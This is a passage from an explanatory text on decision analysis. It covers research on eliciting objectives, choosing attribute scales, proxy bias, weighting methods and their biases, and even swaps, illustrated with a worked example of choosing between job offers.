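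It is a good argument for interviewing more than one person. It is weaker evidence of forgetting, because an executive who runs sales may reasonably leave compensation policy to someone else. Agreeing in a meeting that the company has 39 objectives is also a smaller commitment than holding all 39 personally, especially when the chairman supplied some of them.

### What helps people remember more

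In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues looked for causes and remedies. They asked students why they had just missed many of their objectives for buying a poster. About half of the 78 who gave usable answers said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought enough. The researchers also sorted each master list from the earlier studies into four categories and found that students' own objectives bunched in some of them. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category, compared with the 1.8 expected without bunching. But the researchers chose each student's best category after seeing the results. Even someone who remembered objectives at random would have a best category that beat the average, so some of the gap would appear anyway.

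Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives unaided. After seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added 4.5 more, which they rated nearly as important as the originals (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9). The headings may have helped, or students may have added more because they tried a second time. In a test with 158 business students, some got headings at the start, some got examples and some got neither. Those with headings wrote longer lists but missed as many items on a master list as those with no help, an average of 7.9. Students who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so a more varied set might have done less harm. But psychologists have found the same effect in memory tests, where seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

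In the largest experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then tried again under one of six instructions. Five of the six instructions began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and that the ones they miss matter just as much.

| Instruction | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
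| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Telling people that their work was incomplete helped far more than asking them to check it, which had almost no effect. Headings added little beyond the warning, since the difference between 3.56 and 2.77 could be chance. The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the first ones (7.2 and 7.3).

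### Reminding people or giving them ideas

Bond and colleagues conclude that people fail to bring to mind about half of the objectives that matter to them. But a student who ticks "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" may have liked the phrase when she read it and adopted it as an objective, rather than having forgotten it earlier. The experiments on constructed preferences make this a serious possibility, and it would produce the same numbers.

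The researchers argue that students were unlikely to have ticked extra items to look thorough, since the answers were anonymous and nobody would give high ratings to objectives ticked for show. They also added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored 2.9, compared with 4.7 for improving communication skills, a real objective that only five students had ticked, and 6.8 for the objectives that students had missed and then recognised.

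This test deals well with pretence but hardly at all with suggestion. Someone who sincerely adopted an objective a few days earlier will rate it highly in private too. The comparison with the bogus item is also lopsided, because students had ticked every objective they were said to have missed but never had the chance to tick the bogus one. It mainly shows that people rate what they have chosen above what they haven't. A stricter test would scatter a dozen attractive but irrelevant objectives through the master list and count how many the students ticked.

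The number of objectives students seem to miss also depends on the list. They ticked about half of whatever they saw, so a longer list would probably have made them look more forgetful. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends, and their internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who missed only one of those lost very little. So the finding that people omit half of their objectives does not show that they omit half of their ends. The researchers also say they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

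The 2010 experiments better support the claim that people forget objectives, because the students who received only a warning had no list to copy the additional objectives from. The warning may have pushed some of them to invent a few, particularly those who had to find nine, but students given no target still added 2.8 on average, an increase of over 40%. So people do forget some objectives, though probably fewer than the master lists imply. With headings and a second attempt, the doctoral students recovered about a quarter of the relevant objectives missing from their first lists. For the other three quarters, nobody can tell whether the students had forgotten them or got the idea from the master list.

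An objective that the woman choosing a job picked up from a list can still be a good one if she would endorse it on reflection. But whoever compiles the list has some influence over what she ends up wanting, and a recruiter's list would differ from her partner's. The same applies to lists drafted by language models. Bond and colleagues recommend an order of work that limits this influence. She first writes her own list, then tries to double it, then uses categories, and looks at anybody else's list only at the end. An analyst who marks which objectives came from the last step can later ask her why each of those is important.

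## Choosing how to measure each objective

The woman with three job offers now has to choose an attribute, or scale, for each of her three objectives. Keeney and Gregory complain in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) that people typically give this choice too little thought. They distinguish three types of attribute.

A natural attribute is a scale in general use that measures the objective directly, such as dollars for pay or hours for evenings at home. A constructed attribute is a scale that someone writes for a particular decision, usually a few numbered levels with a description of each. Her 0-to-4 scale for learning is an example, and analysts have written such scales even for cultural values. A proxy attribute measures something related to the objective, such as tonnes of a pollutant when the objective is to reduce the illness it causes.

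Even a natural attribute can contain a value judgement. If a safety agency counts deaths, an 80-year-old's death has the same weight as a 20-year-old's, but if it counts years of life lost, the younger person's death has several times the weight. Whoever picks the scale therefore makes that tradeoff before anyone discusses weights.

Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to have five properties.

| Property | What it requires | A measure that fails, in the job example |
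|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each score describes a definite outcome | "Good" or "fair" for learning |
| Comprehensive | The scale covers the whole range of outcomes | Base salary, if one employer also pays a large bonus |
| Direct | It measures the objective itself | Commuting minutes, for evenings at home |
| Operational | People can get the information in practice | How much she will feel she has learned in ten years |
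| Understandable | The decision maker knows what a score means | A 7.3 on a workplace index whose formula she has never seen |

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise using natural units where possible and a carefully constructed scale where there are none. They credit Keeney and Gregory with recommending these two types of measure for fundamental objectives. Both types avoid the problems of proxies, so a proxy is the last resort, and by definition it fails the test of directness.

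### Writing a constructed scale

Learning has no natural unit. Hours of training would be easy to count, but they are a proxy, since she could sit through many hours and learn little. She writes this scale instead:

| Level | What the job offers | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The work uses only skills she already has | |
| 1 | She learns the employer's own systems, which are of little use elsewhere | C |
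| 2 | She learns one skill that other employers look for, mostly by teaching herself | A |
| 3 | She learns one such skill, and an experienced colleague reviews her work at least every two weeks | B |
| 4 | She learns two or more such skills, with reviews at least as often | |

She can check the wording by asking a friend to score the jobs from the descriptions and her notes. If the friend's scores differ from hers, the descriptions need more work. The scale also has no level for a job that would teach her two skills without any reviews. If she adds such a job to level 3, she is deciding that a second skill is worth as much to her as regular reviews.

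The descriptions protect her against some of the habits people have when using scales. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list several, including a tendency to use most of a scale even when the things being rated differ little. Without descriptions, she might score three very similar jobs 0, 2 and 4. People may also judge the same performance differently when a scale counts failures instead of successes, so she should notice whether she is counting evenings at home or evenings lost to work.

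The survey of paper towel buyers in *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* (MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros, 2007) contains both good and poor wording. It rated towels from 1 to 3 on several qualities. The absorbency ratings meant that a towel could soak up a spill 2.5, 4 or 5 inches across, about the size of a tomato slice, a donut and a saucer, which anyone could check with a ruler. A softness rating of 2 meant "average softness", which depends on the towels the reader has used.

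The survey also shows the risk of treating the numbers on a scale as amounts. In the researchers' estimates, going from 1 to 2 on absorbency added nearly four times as much to a towel's appeal as going from 2 to 3. Similarly, the woman may care a great deal about moving from level 1 to level 2, where her skills start to be useful elsewhere, and much less about moving from 3 to 4. Until she judges how much each step matters to her, the levels only put jobs in order. The value function v in the additive model represents those judgments.

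*Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes one way to make that judgement. A project to rank threats to animal health for the British environment ministry used a constructed scale of public concern with five levels. Officials compared the levels in pairs and described each difference in value in words, such as "very weak". Software called Macbeth then calculated a value for each level to fit these answers, and the officials could adjust the values within limits.

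### Why people give proxies too much weight

Someone deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions needs to know how much illness the cuts would prevent, which is a question of fact, and how much preventing that illness is worth, which is a question of values. If an analyst asks her to trade money directly against emissions, she has to answer both questions at once in her head. Keeney and Raiffa argued in 1976 that such inferences might be too complex for people to make consistently.

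Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) tested this idea in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* with choices about pollution control. Each participant made two sets of utility assessments. In the first, the outcomes combined the cost of pollution control with the amount of pollution-related illness. The second kept the cost but used the level of emissions as a proxy for illness.

According to expected utility theory, the first set of answers determines what the second should be:

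U(cost, emissions) = Σ p(illness | emissions) · u(cost, illness)

The sum is over the possible levels of illness, and p is the probability of each level of illness at a given level of emissions. Once a person has stated her preferences about cost and illness, and the probabilities are known, she has no further value judgement to make about emissions. Yet nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than the theory prescribes. The bias was large, and it substantially reduced expected utility in a simulated policy decision.

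Fischer and colleagues compared three models of how people might have reached their answers. In the "best guess" model, people assume the likeliest level of illness, and in the "worst case" model, they assume the most harmful one. In the "relative importance" model, people set the weights by their general attitude to how important one objective is compared with another, without working out a rate of exchange. The results strongly favoured this third model.

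A hypothetical example shows why that rule gives a proxy too much weight. Suppose a person gives illness a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4, so that illness counts 1.5 times as much. Cutting emissions, the proxy for illness, from their highest level to their lowest would move expected illness across only half of its range, because the weather and people's exposure also affect it. If each extra case of illness is equally bad, emissions should count half as much as illness, or 0.75 times as much as cost. That gives weights of about 0.43 for emissions and 0.57 for cost. But someone who only asks whether health matters more than money will choose 0.6 and 0.4 again.

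The experiment covered a single problem, and there has been little follow-up. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt reviewed the field 28 years later, called the effect proxy bias, and cited only this experiment as evidence for it. They also knew of no descriptive research on how the choice of attribute affects an analysis. The relative importance model gives a good reason to expect the same error in other decisions, but how large it is there is unknown.

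The woman could make the error with her commute. Suppose one job would save her 30 minutes of commuting a day, or 2.5 hours a week. She expects to use half of that time for evenings at home and the other half to start later in the morning. She values each weekly evening hour at $2,000 a year, so the shorter commute is worth 1.25 × $2,000 = $2,500 a year. If an analyst asks about the commute alone and she answers $5,000, she has doubled its weight. Her answer would be right only if all the time saved became evening time.

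If the job with the shorter commute paid $4,000 less, this error would lead her to take it and be $1,500 a year worse off by her own values. Even if the share is not exactly half but anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, the commute is worth between $1,250 and $3,750, still less than the pay she would give up.

If she said $5,000 because she also values the extra sleep, then sleep belongs on her list as a separate objective.

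### Stand-ins for qualities that are hard to judge

Shoppers have a similar problem when the quality they care about is hard to see. MacDonald and colleagues call such a quality a crux attribute, and an easily judged feature that people associate with it a sentinel attribute. In their example, airbags seem very important to car buyers, although the buyers' goal is to survive a crash. Crashworthiness is the crux attribute and airbags are the sentinel attribute.

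In the paper towel survey, the suspected sentinel was quilting, because manufacturers heavily advertise quilted towels as more absorbent. People who had bought paper towels in the previous six months made ten choices between imaginary towels, all at the same price. One group saw no ratings for absorbency, softness or strength. A second group was told that every towel rated 2 out of 3 on all three qualities, and a third was given ratings that differed between towels. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, with 0 meaning no effect.

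| | No ratings (70 people) | Same ratings for all towels (73) | Different ratings (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quilting | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Importance of recycled content | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Importance of absorbency | | | 0.34 |

By these estimates, if every possible towel were on sale, quilted towels would get about 94% of choices in the first group, 79% in the second and 72% in the third. Quilting mattered most when people had no better information, and much less once they could choose absorbency itself.

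The pattern is striking, but the researchers did not calculate margins of error for these figures. The importance of recycled content also halved between the first two groups, although the researchers did not find that it stood in for any of the three qualities, so something else may explain part of the fall in quilting's importance. They also point out that quilting in the first group (0.38) mattered at least as much as absorbency in the third (0.34), but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the measure has a maximum of 0.5 for a feature with two versions and 0.67 for one with three.

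It is sensible to rely on quilting when absorbency is unknown, but a mistake to give it more weight than its connection with absorbency justifies. The survey did not measure how strong that connection is. It does show that the weight people give a feature depends on what information is available, much as attributes gain importance when a shopping tool includes them.

### Repairing a proxy, or keeping it

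The most thorough remedy is to build a model that relates the proxy to the fundamental objective and ask people to weight only the objective, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend. They class proxy bias among the biases that are difficult to correct, but this approach avoids the need to correct it because nobody has to value the proxy. The commute calculation is a small model of this kind. For emissions, specialists would estimate the illness caused, and the decision maker would say how much she would pay to prevent it.

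*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes computer simulations of this approach. The simulated decision maker receives a list of attributes that somebody else chose, as buyers often do. She identifies her own objectives, estimates how the attributes affect them and then weights the objectives. Her stated preferences contain less error than when she weights the attributes directly, unless there are only a few attributes and objectives. A plausible reason for the exception is that each estimated link can introduce error, so in a small problem the extra judgements may add more error than they remove. How much real people would benefit depends on whether their errors resemble the simulated ones.

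A simpler remedy is to state the link beside the scale. In place of "30 minutes less commuting a day", the woman would see "30 minutes less commuting a day, which gives about 1.25 more evening hours at home a week". The analyst can also ask about the commute and the evenings separately and show her both answers. If her answers are $5,000 and $2,500, she has either overweighted the commute or left something off her list.

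Sometimes the link is too uncertain for any of this to work well. A regulator can measure a chimney's emissions, but to forecast the illness they will cause, she needs to know where the wind carries them, who breathes them in and what a small dose does, and specialists may disagree widely at each step. Each side in a dispute can then pick the forecast that suits it, while both can accept a measurement in tonnes. A proxy can also rank options correctly on the objective it stands for. If several plants would emit the same pollutant in the same place, the one that emits least will cause the least illness, whatever the exact link between emissions and illness.

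But the proxy isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Any price per tonne implies some belief about how much illness a tonne causes, so people who refuse to estimate that link still act on an estimate that nobody has examined. Giving a range, such as the quarter to three quarters for the commute, is usually better than giving no estimate.

Montibeller's account of a project for the UN's food and health agencies shows how much can depend on such estimates. A group of experts ranked seven categories of low-moisture food, such as cereals and nuts, by their overall impact on trade and health. The group measured the burden of disease in years of healthy life lost in outbreaks since 1990, though these records are only a proxy for future illness. It also scored how vulnerable each food was, for example by the share of products that become riskier if people mishandle them after buying them. For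 three of these measures the experts had to rely on their own judgement, and the ranges they gave were very wide.

Cereals and grains ranked first on the baseline estimates. When the analysts used the low and high ends of the range that experts thought most likely, dried protein products moved slightly ahead.

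## Setting weights from the ranges at stake

Once each objective has a scale, the woman has to say how much each should count. She can't say how important pay is until she knows how much pay is at stake. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes someone who calls salary the most important goal in choosing a job but would not take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. These positions are consistent because a person can care a lot about salary and very little about 10 marks.

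In the additive model, the weight on pay measures the value of going from the lowest salary offered, $75,000, to the highest, $90,000. If the offers ran only from $75,000 to $76,000, that weight should be one fifteenth as large relative to the other weights, even though she would care about money as much as before.

### Five ways to ask

In swing weighting, she imagines a job with the worst level of everything: $75,000, 10 evening hours and level 1 for learning. The analyst asks which of the three she would most like to raise to its best level. She picks pay and gives that swing 100 points. By comparison, going from 10 evening hours to 16 is worth 80 points to her, and going from level 1 to level 3 for learning is worth 20. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With straight-line values, the scores are:

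| | Pay (0.5) | Evenings (0.4) | Learning (0.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Job B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Job C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

She can check the weights by converting them to dollars. If $15,000 a year has a weight of 0.5 and six evening hours a week have a weight of 0.4, one weekly hour is worth $2,000 a year to her. By the same arithmetic, one level of learning is worth $1,500. Job B offers six more hours and one more level than A, which together are worth $13,500, but it pays $15,000 less, so A leads by $1,500 a year.

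The analyst can also ask for such prices directly, using indifference tradeoffs. One job pays $75,000 and leaves 16 evening hours, and another leaves 10 but is otherwise the same. What would the second have to pay to be equally attractive? If she says $87,000, then

w₂·[v₂(16) − v₂(10)] = w₁·[v₁($87,000) − v₁($75,000)], so w₂ = 0.8·w₁

If she also says that going from level 1 to level 3 for learning is worth $3,000, then w₃ = 0.2·w₁, and the weights are again 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The strength of this method is that every answer is an amount she can picture. But the questions are hard, and matching two jobs can produce different weights from choosing between them. (The method of even swaps uses similar judgements and needs no weights at all.)

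Direct rating is much quicker. She rates the importance of each objective out of 100, with no mention of ranges. She might give learning 60 because it matters to her in life, even though the three jobs differ by only two levels on it.

Rank-based weights ask even less of her, since she only puts the swings in order. A common formula, used in a method called SMARTER, takes the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order. With n objectives, the one in position k gets

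w = (1/n)·(1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/n)

For three objectives, this gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The method suits people who can rank their concerns but would be making up any number they gave. Its drawback is that she gets the same weights whether evenings matter nearly as much as pay or hardly at all.

In Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, she compares criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). She can answer in words, and because the comparisons overlap, the analyst can measure how consistent she is. But if she thinks in the same proportions as her swing points, pay is 1.25 times as important as evenings. The scale has only whole numbers, so she has to say 1 or 2, and her choice decides which job wins.

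The table gives the results of all five methods, with invented answers.

| Method | Her answers | Weights on pay, evenings, learning | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 100, 80, 20 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Indifference tradeoffs | $12,000 for six hours, $3,000 for two levels | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Direct rating | 100, 80, 60 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
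| Rank-based | Pay, evenings, learning | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Pairwise, rounding down | Pay equals evenings; 5 and 4 times learning | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Pairwise, rounding up | Pay twice evenings; 5 and 4 times learning | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

People also get different weights from different methods. Pöyhönen compared five methods in an online experiment and attributes the differences mainly to the numbers each method suggests. People start from the given number and move in roughly even steps. Someone who begins by giving the least important of four objectives 10 points might rate them 10, 20, 40 and 70. Starting with 100 for the most important, the same person might rate them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top objective gets half the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second. Verbal scales don't avoid this problem. People chose "strongly more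 important" 22% of the time on Saaty's scale, where it stands for a ratio of 5, and still chose it 18% of the time on a revised scale where it stood for 2.33.

Pöyhönen concludes that all the methods are equally acceptable if an analyst guides the decision maker through consistency checks. This seems too generous to methods that leave out the ranges, given the experiments on range neglect described below.

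### Rank reversal

The analytic hierarchy process has also drawn criticism for how it scores the options. In its original form, the options' scores on each objective are shares that sum to 1. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding an option can therefore reverse the order of the others.

For example, suppose the woman considers only pay and evenings and weights them equally. She judges A four times as good as B on pay, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. She judges B three times as good as A on evenings, so the shares are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Then another employer makes an offer identical to A. The pay shares become 0.44 for each of the identical jobs and 0.11 for B, and the evening shares become 0.2 each and 0.6. Now B wins by 0.36 to 0.32, although she has learned nothing new about A or B.

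Saaty replied that reversals can be legitimate, because people sometimes value an option partly for being rare, and a copy makes it less rare. That makes sense for a hat, but a salary of $90,000 buys the same things whether or not a second employer offers it. Later versions of the method let the user divide each score by the best option's score on that objective, so a copy no longer causes a reversal. Pöyhönen traces the reversals to the rescaling of scores whenever the set of options changes. The additive model also rescales scores, so an analyst who uses swing weights can get reversals too.

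### Adding an option without changing the weights

Suppose the woman gets a fourth offer, job D, with 16 evening hours, a salary of $60,000 and level 2 for learning. B is better than D on pay and learning and equal on evenings, so D should make no difference to the choice between A and B. But the salaries now run from $60,000 to $90,000, so B's salary moves from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

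| | Before D | With D, weights unchanged | With D, pay swing raised from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Job C | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Job D | | 0.45 | 0.30 |

If she keeps her old weights, B wins easily. Those weights now imply that an evening hour is worth $4,000 a year, twice what she said before. The range of salaries has doubled, so the swing in pay should get 200 points instead of 100. A then wins again, and its lead is still worth $1,500 a year.

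A and B tie when she raises the pay swing to 180, so she has to make more than 80% of the correction for A to stay ahead.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on whether people adjust their weights to the ranges at stake. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). The index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoffs. Fischer also found that tradeoffs put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods, so it isn't obvious that tradeoffs come closest to what people want.

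Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber also reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods they tried, and Monat puts their average on the index at 0.34. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, weights from pairwise comparisons and direct ratings changed less with the ranges than weights from the swing and tradeoff methods did. The pairwise comparisons did poorly even though people evaluated the options before the objectives, which some analysts had hoped would make them notice the ranges.

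One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people imagine plausible ranges and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron later found clear sensitivity to ranges in only one of six experiments, the one with made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that people could not relate to anything they knew. On this view, the woman's direct rating of pay reflects the salaries she considers normal for someone like her. The rating may be sensible, but it is based on a different range from the one in the model.

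Monat therefore proposes changing the scale instead of the weights. The decision maker names a terrible level and an excellent level from her own experience, and these become 0 and 10 on the scale, regardless of the options. Monat tested this on 42 graduate students and staff, who compared three cars priced within $200 of each other. With personal scales and plain importance ratings, everyone ranked the cars in the expected order. With swing weights, 41 of the 42 picked the expected car, but six ranked the cheapest car above the second cheapest, even though the second cheapest had the same performance score and slightly better mileage and style. Two thirds preferred importance ratings to swing weights.

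Monat chose cases with nearly equal prices to expose the weakness of swing weights, so the test favours the proposal. Preferring the cheapest car isn't plainly a mistake, because it saved $100 in exchange for one mile per gallon and one point for style. The method also had people rate importance without reference to the extremes they had just named. The prices they called terrible ran from $22,000 to $60,000. Someone whose price scale is four times as wide as another's should give price a higher weight, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

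A simpler precaution is to keep the ranges in the question but set them wide enough at the start. If the woman had said how much she would value going from $60,000, the lowest salary she would consider, to $90,000, the highest she expects, job D would not have changed her weights.

### Splitting one objective into two

Suppose she divides evenings at home into evenings with her partner and evenings for exercise. Job B is best on both and job A is worst. If the two together matter as much as evenings at home did, their swings should get 80 points in total, perhaps 40 each. But each sounds important by itself, so she gives each one 60.

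Pay now has 100 of the 240 points, the two kinds of evening together have 120, and learning has 20. B beats A by 0.58 to 0.46, and C also edges past A if it is two thirds of the way up both new scales. Splitting the evenings objective in two has raised the value placed on an evening hour from $2,000 to $3,000.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this by giving people the same three objectives broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that were broken down in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when weights were inferred from judgements of whole options. They attribute it to detail making an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. Range neglect would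 have the same result, because the gain from more evenings with her partner is only part of the gain from more evenings, and she may not lower her rating enough to reflect that.

These results are averages, which can mislead. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that when people disagree, the average weights of a large group drift towards equality, so an objective with more parts collects more weight even if no individual is biased. Pöyhönen gives an example in which a group's average weight on an objective rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when the objective was divided, while one member's weight barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79. In a later experiment on individuals, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute did change people's weights, but it could lower them as well as raise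 them. The researchers' explanation is that people mostly use the numbers to show the order of their concerns.

This is a particular problem for rank-based weights, which change when an objective is split even if the person is perfectly consistent. If the woman ranks pay first, the two kinds of evening next and learning last, the formula gives evenings a total weight of 0.42, up from 0.28 before the split.

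An analyst can avoid some of this by weighting the main objectives first and then dividing each weight among the parts. This introduces another bias, because people avoid very high and very low weights for main objectives. When an objective has few parts, each then gets a large share. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) found signs of this pattern in a collection of 61 environmental and energy projects. Some analysts hide the parts until people have weighted the main objectives, which at least stops the amount of detail from influencing those first weights.

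Warning people about the splitting bias doesn't always prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested whether instruction and training would remove the bias. They used a real dispute over regulating a lake and river system, with local residents and university students as participants. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even among people told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as an exercise in arithmetic. Pöyhönen had found that learning about the methods could reduce the biases, but describes the groups as small and the results as very preliminary.

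### The pull towards equal shares

People also tend to spread things evenly over whatever categories they see. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call the result partition dependence. In one of their studies, students at Duke University divided financial aid among income groups. Some saw the lower incomes split into several groups and the higher ones lumped together, and others saw the reverse. Each part of the income range received more money when it was split into more groups.

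This result has held up well. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the studies with 607 Americans online. The financial aid effect was again very large, at 2.1 standard deviations compared with 3.5 originally. In a study of donations to charitable funds, the effect fell from 1.3 to 0.4. A reviewer quoted in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) had warned that Duke students might take decisions about Duke's aid more seriously than strangers would, so the two financial aid figures aren't strictly comparable. Williams et al. (2020) describe another replication in which the effect stayed strong even when people saw both ways of grouping the incomes, which suggests that showing someone two versions of a list may not fix the problem.

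Other findings have been weaker. In a study of wine choices, Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience, but Li found no such difference. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect from distributing sweets among bowls in different ways. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) tested probability judgements with 603 people and mostly confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

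None of these experiments elicited weights, and Marttunen and colleagues doubt that the results apply directly to weighting. They found no evidence of equal weighting in 96 published sets of weights for two to four main objectives, taken from ten of their projects. People may still have moved their weights closer together than they meant to, and nobody knows what their weights would have been otherwise. Saaty's scale also limits how far apart weights can be. With ten objectives, none can have a weight above 0.5.

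If the pull towards equality is steady, an analyst can try to undo it. Jacobi and Hobbs do this in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), on the assumption that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. In a simplified form, for n objectives,

stated weight = a·(1/n) + (1 − a)·(intended weight)

where a is the strength of the pull. If a is 0.2, the woman's stated weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to intended weights of about 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, which increases A's lead over B. But the analyst has to estimate a, and the correction treats any wish for nearly equal weights as partly a mistake. It seems better to show her the corrected weights as a question than to put them straight into the model.

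### How far the weights can move

The method, the ranges and the layout of the list can all shift the weights, so the analyst needs to know how large a shift would change the answer. Sensitivity analysis varies one input while holding the others in a fixed relation. Here the analyst varies w, the weight on pay, and keeps evenings and learning in the ratio of 4 to 1. B has the best level on both, so it scores 1 − w, while A scores w + 0.1·(1 − w). The scores are equal when w is about 0.47.

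Her weight of 0.5 is close to that line, and the weights on pay in the table of methods fall on both sides of it. She will probably find it easier to think in dollars. If a level of learning is worth $1,500, B overtakes A once a weekly evening hour is worth more than $2,250 a year, and she put it at $2,000. Few people know the value of their evenings that precisely. Rather than rely on A's lead of 0.05, she would do better to think more about what an evening hour is worth to her, or to treat the two jobs as roughly equal and find out more about them.

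No set of weights makes C the best job if her values follow straight lines, because C matches a mixture of one third A and two thirds B on pay and evenings but offers less learning than that mixture. C can be the best job if the first few extra dollars and hours matter more to her than later ones. For example, if C's salary were worth 0.5 to her instead of 0.33, and its evenings 0.8 instead of 0.67, C would score 0.57 with the original weights and beat both A and B. The analyst should therefore ask how much the early gains matter to her compared with later ones before she turns C down.

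## Making tradeoffs one at a time with even swaps

An analyst can help the woman set weights and see how much they could change before the answer does, but most people choosing a job have no analyst. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote *Smart Choices* (1999) for general readers like them. The book replaces weights and scores with tradeoffs made one at a time.

### The PrOACT steps

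The book calls its method PrOACT, after problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and tradeoffs. The woman starts by stating the problem, and "which of these three jobs should I take?" may be too narrow if she could also stay where she is. She then lists her objectives and looks for more alternatives, much as in value-focused thinking. For the consequences, she fills in a table that describes in ordinary units what each option would give her on each objective. She already has one, with dollars, hours and levels of learning. (The book adds uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions for harder cases, but three firm offers hardly need them.)

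Before making any tradeoffs, she looks for dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. She can drop Job D, which offered $60,000, 16 evening hours and level 2 for learning, because B pays more, offers more learning and leaves as many evening hours free. She doesn't need to decide how much an evening is worth to her first. Dropping D also avoids the trouble it caused with her weights.

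### Making the options equal

None of the jobs A, B and C dominates another, so she has to make tradeoffs. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa's article *Even Swaps*, first published in 1998, starts with a choice that needs none, in which someone who only wants the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco finds the lowest fare and buys it. Even swaps turn a choice with several objectives into a choice with one. She changes an option on one objective and decides what change on another would make the option as attractive to her as before. Once all the options are equal on an objective, she can ignore that objective.

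She first sets learning to level 2 for every job. She values each level at $1,500 a year. B drops from level 3 to level 2, so its salary has to rise to $76,500 to compensate. C rises from level 1 to level 2, so its salary falls to $78,500. She then sets evenings to 14 hours, valuing each weekly hour at $2,000.

| | Original offer | Learning equal | Evenings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | $90,000, 10 hours, level 2 | $90,000, 10 hours | $82,000 |
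| Job B | $75,000, 16 hours, level 3 | $76,500, 16 hours | $80,500 |
| Job C | $80,000, 14 hours, level 1 | $78,500, 14 hours | $78,500 |

Only salary is left, and A is ahead by $1,500. The order is the same as with the additive scores because she used the same prices in both.

The authors' own example is a consultant who wants to rent an office.

| | Commute (minutes) | Clients nearby | Office services | Size (square feet) | Monthly rent |
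|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkway | 45 | 50% | A | 800 | $1,850 |
| Lombard | 25 | 80% | B | 700 | $1,700 |
| Baranov | 20 | 70% | C | 500 | $1,500 |
| Montana | 25 | 85% | A | 950 | $1,900 |
| Pierpoint | 30 | 75% | C | 700 | $1,750 |

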